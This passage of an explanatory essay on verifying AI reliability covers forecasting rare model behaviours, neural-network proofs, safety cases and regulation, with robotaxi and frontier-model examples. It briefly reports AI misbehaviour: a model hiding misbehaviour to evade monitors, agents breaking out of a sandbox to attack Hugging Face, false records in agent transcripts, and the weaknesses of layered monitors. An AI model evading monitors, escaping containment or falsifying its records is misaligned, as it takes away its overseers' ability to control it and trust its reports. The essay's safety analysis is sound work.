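*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed a way to get more information from a small test. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did so in a single run. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, so they can detect a one-in-a-million chance without a million runs.

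Most prompts have a negligible probability, and a few have a much higher one. The researchers found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. On a suitable logarithmic scale, they form nearly a straight line, which the researchers extended to forecast the highest probabilities for larger numbers of prompts. In their experiments, the forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

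The method relaxes the rule of three by assuming that the rare extremes follow a particular distribution. It also assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, so the forecast no longer applies if users invent a new way to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers also have to name the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method would not have helped OpenAI foresee the problem with goblins.

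### Mathematical proof in place of testing

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no test can do. The property that researchers most often prove about a neural network is local robustness. For an image *x* that the network assigns to a certain class, they try to show that it assigns the same class to every image *x′* that satisfies:

```
|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε   for every pixel value i
```

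The number ε is small, for example the size of a change in brightness too slight for a person to notice. The property matters because tiny changes can fool a network. IEEE Spectrum cites research from 2013 in which invisible changes to individual pixels made a network stop recognising a school bus.

A verification program follows ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, and two hidden units, *h₁* and *h₂*, that both copy it. The output is 3*h₁* − 2*h₂* − 0.6, and a positive output means "stop". If *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1, so is each hidden unit. The program combines the lowest *h₁* with the highest *h₂* and gets a minimum output of 2.7 − 2.2 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it fails to prove that the network always outputs "stop" for *x* in this range.

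In reality, the two units always have the same value, so the output is *x* − 0.6 and never drops below 0.3. The program misses this because it treats the two ranges separately. It can still complete the proof by splitting the input range in half. The calculated minimum is 0.1 from 0.9 to 1.0 and 0.2 from 1.0 to 1.1, so the output is positive everywhere. In a large network, the number of cases can double with every split, so the best programs combine splitting with methods that track how units depend on each other.

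Research groups compare their programs at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. Its test networks range from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Most are far smaller than VGG-16. Qwen3-235B has about 1,700 times as many weights as VGG-16. Proofs get harder as networks grow, and a larger ε makes them harder even for a small network.

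Proving local robustness does not show that a car will drive safely, even for a large network. Each proof covers only images close to one original image, and the camera's next image may not be among them. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian in the original image, the proof guarantees that it will also miss the pedestrian in every nearby one. Real changes, such as rain or a pedestrian taking one step to the left, usually alter many pixels by more than ε.

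Researchers can prove broader properties when the inputs have a clear meaning. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and researchers have proved that some of these networks follow certain rules across a whole range of situations. A camera image doesn't come with labeled quantities like these, so proving that a car never hits a pedestrian would require a definition of a pedestrian, which engineers don't have. Matthieu Roy, a dependability engineer in Toulouse, told IEEE Spectrum that aircraft makers would never accept this kind of software because they would be unable to prove that the plane's systems work correctly.

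Littlewood and Strigini identified another limit, which applies to ordinary software too. A proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. For example, engineers could prove that a simple safety monitor always brakes when the lidar reports an obstacle within the stopping distance. The car's safety would still depend on the lidar detecting the obstacle and on the road being as dry as the calculation assumed.

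## Whether reliability claims need debugging behind them

It takes a long time to measure how often rare failures happen, and mathematical proofs so far cover only a small part of what a car or a chatbot does. Critics of trained networks add that developers cannot make up for this by understanding the system, because nobody can debug it properly. Defenders reply that people trust many things they cannot explain, including medicines and other drivers.

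### The argument in four steps

The critics seldom set their argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim that a system will be reliable needs either enough data on its results or an understanding of why it fails.
2. When failures are rare and the system keeps changing, there is not enough data.
3. Nobody understands the failures of trained networks well enough to say when the next one will occur.
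4. Nobody can therefore verify the claim.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The argument applies only to rare failures. If a bank says that its chatbot answers 90% of routine questions correctly, someone can check this in an afternoon. Nobody can check that quickly whether a car will kill fewer people than human drivers do, or whether an agent will ever attack another company's servers.

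Some failures in these systems can now be explained. Waymo traced its school-bus fault to one software release, and Xiao and Aranguri traced harmful answers to particular training examples. But these failures had already happened, and a claim about future reliability depends on predicting new ones, which is harder.

### What Marcus, Boiten and Cummings conclude

Marcus worries most about unusual cases. He argues in *Deep Learning* that networks do well on inputs that resemble their training examples but can fail on others. In an experiment he cites, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Testing the models on thousands of ordinary passages would not have revealed this drop. Those models are now obsolete, but results from one setting still may not carry over to another.

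Marcus also expects networks to do worse where the world keeps changing. Google Flu Trends, for example, estimated the spread of flu from internet searches. It did well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. He regards neural networks as one tool among many, well suited to classification tasks with plenty of data, and does not want developers to abandon them.

Boiten reaches the harshest conclusion, that professional responsibility rules out current AI in any serious application. He calls AI safety "intellectually dishonest" when all its techniques rely on testing. He does accept AI in components whose errors the surrounding system can catch, and for tasks such as weather forecasting, where users expect probabilities.

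Boiten argues that nobody should use these systems because nobody can verify them. This assumes that serious work requires verified systems, which would rule out much ordinary software too. It also leaves out the alternative, which for a robotaxi is usually a human driver whose reliability nobody has verified either.

Missy Cummings agrees with much of the diagnosis. She wrote in IEEE Spectrum that developers cannot model every situation, so they can hardly predict how a system will fail. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. In her view, automation has moved human error from driving to writing software, where mistakes stay hidden until something triggers them.

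Yet she considers it irresponsible to call for a ban or even a pause. She wants regulators to set reasonable operating limits for these systems and issue permits accordingly. This is a better response to uncertainty than Boiten's, because limits keep a car out of many unfamiliar situations and regulators can relax them as its record grows.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses this example to defend medical software whose workings are unexplained. London argues that medicine often lacks reliable knowledge of causes, and that in those areas tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

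A plausible explanation can even mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them. Researchers did not discover that two of the drugs were harmful until they compared them with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial and found that more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

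Explanations of neural networks can also mislead. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Boris Babic and colleagues point out that explainable AI typically explains a network by fitting a simpler function to its outputs, while the opaque network still makes the decisions. A doctor who reads the explanation may therefore learn a reason that played no part in the decision.

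Other philosophers have generalised the point. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and can often reach those goals in other ways. In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone can explain the process. The evidence of reliability they accept includes software testing, expert knowledge and a history of successes and failures. They add that a justified belief in an algorithm's result does not settle whether a doctor should act on it.

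These arguments show that trust does not always require an explanation. But someone still needs data to show that the process is reliable, and must first decide what counts as the process. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding this the generality problem. For example, Waymo had a long driving record by September 2025, but almost none of it came from the software release its cars were then using.

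Aspirin avoids this problem because a tablet today contains the same molecule as the tablets in earlier studies. A company that changes the molecule has a new drug and needs new trials. A software company could also keep its product unchanged, but Cummings explains that this would be risky because streets acquire new kinds of buses, scooters and construction zones, and a model that suited the old streets may fail on the new ones. The old record therefore becomes weaker evidence whether or not the developer updates the software.

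Trials miss rare harms even for a drug that never changes. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval and can withdraw a drug.

The comparison is also weaker for systems that act without supervision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds compelling arguments against autonomous black-box algorithms, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor can disregard a program's advice, but a robotaxi acts on its own decisions within a fraction of a second.

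### Drivers who pass a test

Defenders of reliability claims made without debugging argue that observed behaviour should be enough to judge self-driving cars, because it is enough to license human drivers. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour and issues a licence without knowing how the learner's brain recognises a cyclist. Drivers who fail to notice a cyclist often cannot explain why.

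A short driving test works for people because the examiner already knows a great deal about how people behave. Someone who notices pedestrians in the morning will also notice them in the afternoon, and someone who stops for a yellow bus will stop for one with a different advertisement on its side. Nobody can assume this about a trained network. D'Amour and colleagues found networks that scored the same on a standard test but very differently on distorted images. The driving test is therefore a poor argument for trusting a car after a brief trial. Waymo doesn't depend on a brief trial, because its cars have driven about as far as an average American driver would in 20,000 years.

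A more serious difference is that the cars in a fleet share faults, so a fleet can go years without a death and still be as dangerous on average as human drivers. Suppose 3,000 human drivers together cause an average of one death a year, each independently of the others. The chance that they go five years without a death is under 1%. Now suppose that 3,000 robotaxis are safe except for one shared fault, which has a 2% chance each year of causing 50 deaths. They also average one death a year, but their chance of going five years without a death is 0.98^5, or about 90%.

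No robotaxi company has had a disaster of this kind, but there have been milder cases. Waymo had to recall more than 3,000 cars for its school-bus fault, and Cummings describes 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection to the operations centre and caused a traffic jam together. A fault that appears often, like Waymo's, soon shows up in the data. The danger comes from faults that need a rare trigger, such as an unusual storm or a mobile network failure, and then affect many cars at once.

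Shared software also has the advantage that one update can reach every car. Waymo installed its first school-bus fix in under two weeks, whereas Austin's police would have to correct thousands of human drivers one at a time. But a company gets this advantage only if it finds the right fault, so debugging matters more to the safety of a fleet than to that of an individual driver.

### Safeguards around an unexplained model

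Developers can also accept that a model has unknown faults and surround it with safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm.

This works well when a safeguard can recognise every failure that matters. If a language model writes a mathematical proof and a program checks each step, the program will reject a wrong proof, and nobody has to find out why the model made the mistake. The critics' first premise is then too narrow, because engineers can rely on understanding the safeguard instead of the network. Boiten accepts this when he makes an exception for components whose errors can be reliably detected.

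For most other tasks, safeguards are imperfect, and their combined strength depends on whether they miss the same actions. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three miss only one dangerous action in a million. But if one dangerous action in a thousand is a kind none of them can detect, at least one in a thousand gets through. Each safeguard could still miss only 1% in its own tests, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

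In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. They ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs each. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

AI systems have further reasons to fail in this way. A model that misbehaves may also hide it, as GPT-6 Astra could when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors. A monitor built on a similar model may have the same blind spots. Adding a person doesn't guarantee independence either. Uber's supervisor in Tempe was looking down when the software failed, and in Austin a remote worker mistakenly overrode a Waymo car that had correctly stopped.

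OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models. It now considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system. Attacking the whole system gives better evidence than testing each layer separately, because the attacker has to get past every layer at once. But it covers only the methods the attacking models try.

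### The safety case

Many safety engineers prefer to combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to the paper, safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for machine learning in cars.

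Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how the work begins. The designers draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, state the conditions in which it will operate, and define what harm and how much risk they would accept. They then support the main claim with smaller ones and attach evidence to each. For a robotaxi that meets a school bus, part of an invented safety case might look like this:

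| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a stopped bus and its signals | Tests on recorded stops in rain, low sun and darkness | The software misses an extended stop arm |
| The car stays still while the stop arm is out | Simulated encounters after every software change | The planner moves the car to clear the way for another vehicle |
| Remote staff cannot make the car pass the bus | Review and tests of the written code | The car drives on after a wrong answer |
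| The company notices violations | A comparison of its own counts with those from bus cameras | Police cite a car for a violation that the company missed |

Waymo's August 2025 release would have refuted the claim about staying still, and the remote worker's wrong answer in January would have refuted the claim about remote staff. Both failures looked the same from outside, because each time a car passed a bus. The company therefore has to debug each violation to learn which claim was false. Tests can support the claim about detection, so the company does not have to explain every weight in the perception network.

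The best-known standard for this approach in cars is UL 4600, which Koopman largely wrote and the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, lists hazards that developers must consider, and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. The rate at which cars pass school buses could be one. If that rate rises above its limit, the safety case is wrong even if nobody has been hurt, so the indicators are useful when crashes are too rare to count.

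For language models, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

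The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main guidelines. Developers would review the training data, avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and set up live monitoring that can pause a run. They would also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which should help with the kind of false records METR found. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models.

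In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists a postmortem and a search for the root cause of each misalignment incident among the proposed steps. He praises the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed for approval, and dangerous development could continue with official endorsement. Long similarly argues that safety engineers who apply their methods to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems.

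Older industries have also produced flawed safety paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe. A safety case is better than a bare claim because outsiders can challenge each step of the argument, but only if they have the evidence to do so and the power to reject the case.

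Westover's criticism is strongest for claims about what a very capable model would do when it has an opportunity to cause harm, because tests may not reproduce that opportunity. It is weaker for claims about how self-driving cars behave around school buses, where engineers can state the correct behaviour and repeat the situation thousands of times.

### What regulators ask about causes

American regulators ask about causes mainly after something has gone wrong. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal law does not require them to explain a driving network before they put it on the road. A company that recalls a vehicle must describe the defect, and NHTSA's form has a space for the cause. But companies can answer vaguely, as Waymo did on construction zones when it left open whether planning or perception had failed. During an investigation the agency can ask for more, as it did when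 it requested an explanation of each school-bus violation.

California's vehicle regulator set a different condition for reviewing Waymo's freeway ban. It wants evidence of what the cars can handle. A company could provide that by showing good results, even without fully explaining the earlier failures.

Developers of the largest AI models face separate rules in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or count as general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. The California act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, but it does not have to give a root cause.

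The EU asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the law. Companies that sign it agree to include a root-cause analysis when they report a serious incident. The analysis must describe, to the best of the company's knowledge, the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that produced them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A company can meet much of this requirement from its logs, without tracing the failure to training examples or weights.

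The EU's AI Act has separate rules for failure rates and their causes in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and after a serious incident they must investigate and take corrective action. Driverless vehicles come under different EU approval rules, which require manufacturers to document how the design deals with hazards.

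Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is still bringing into force, bases its main standard on results. Self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to understand and reduce risks, not to assign blame. They could give the public an independent account of why a car failed, as the NTSB does in the United States.

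British policy on AI models is less demanding. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the government's AI Security Institute sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent and says it is not seeking to impose requirements on frontier developers. It hopes that best practice developed with them could later inform formal technical standards.
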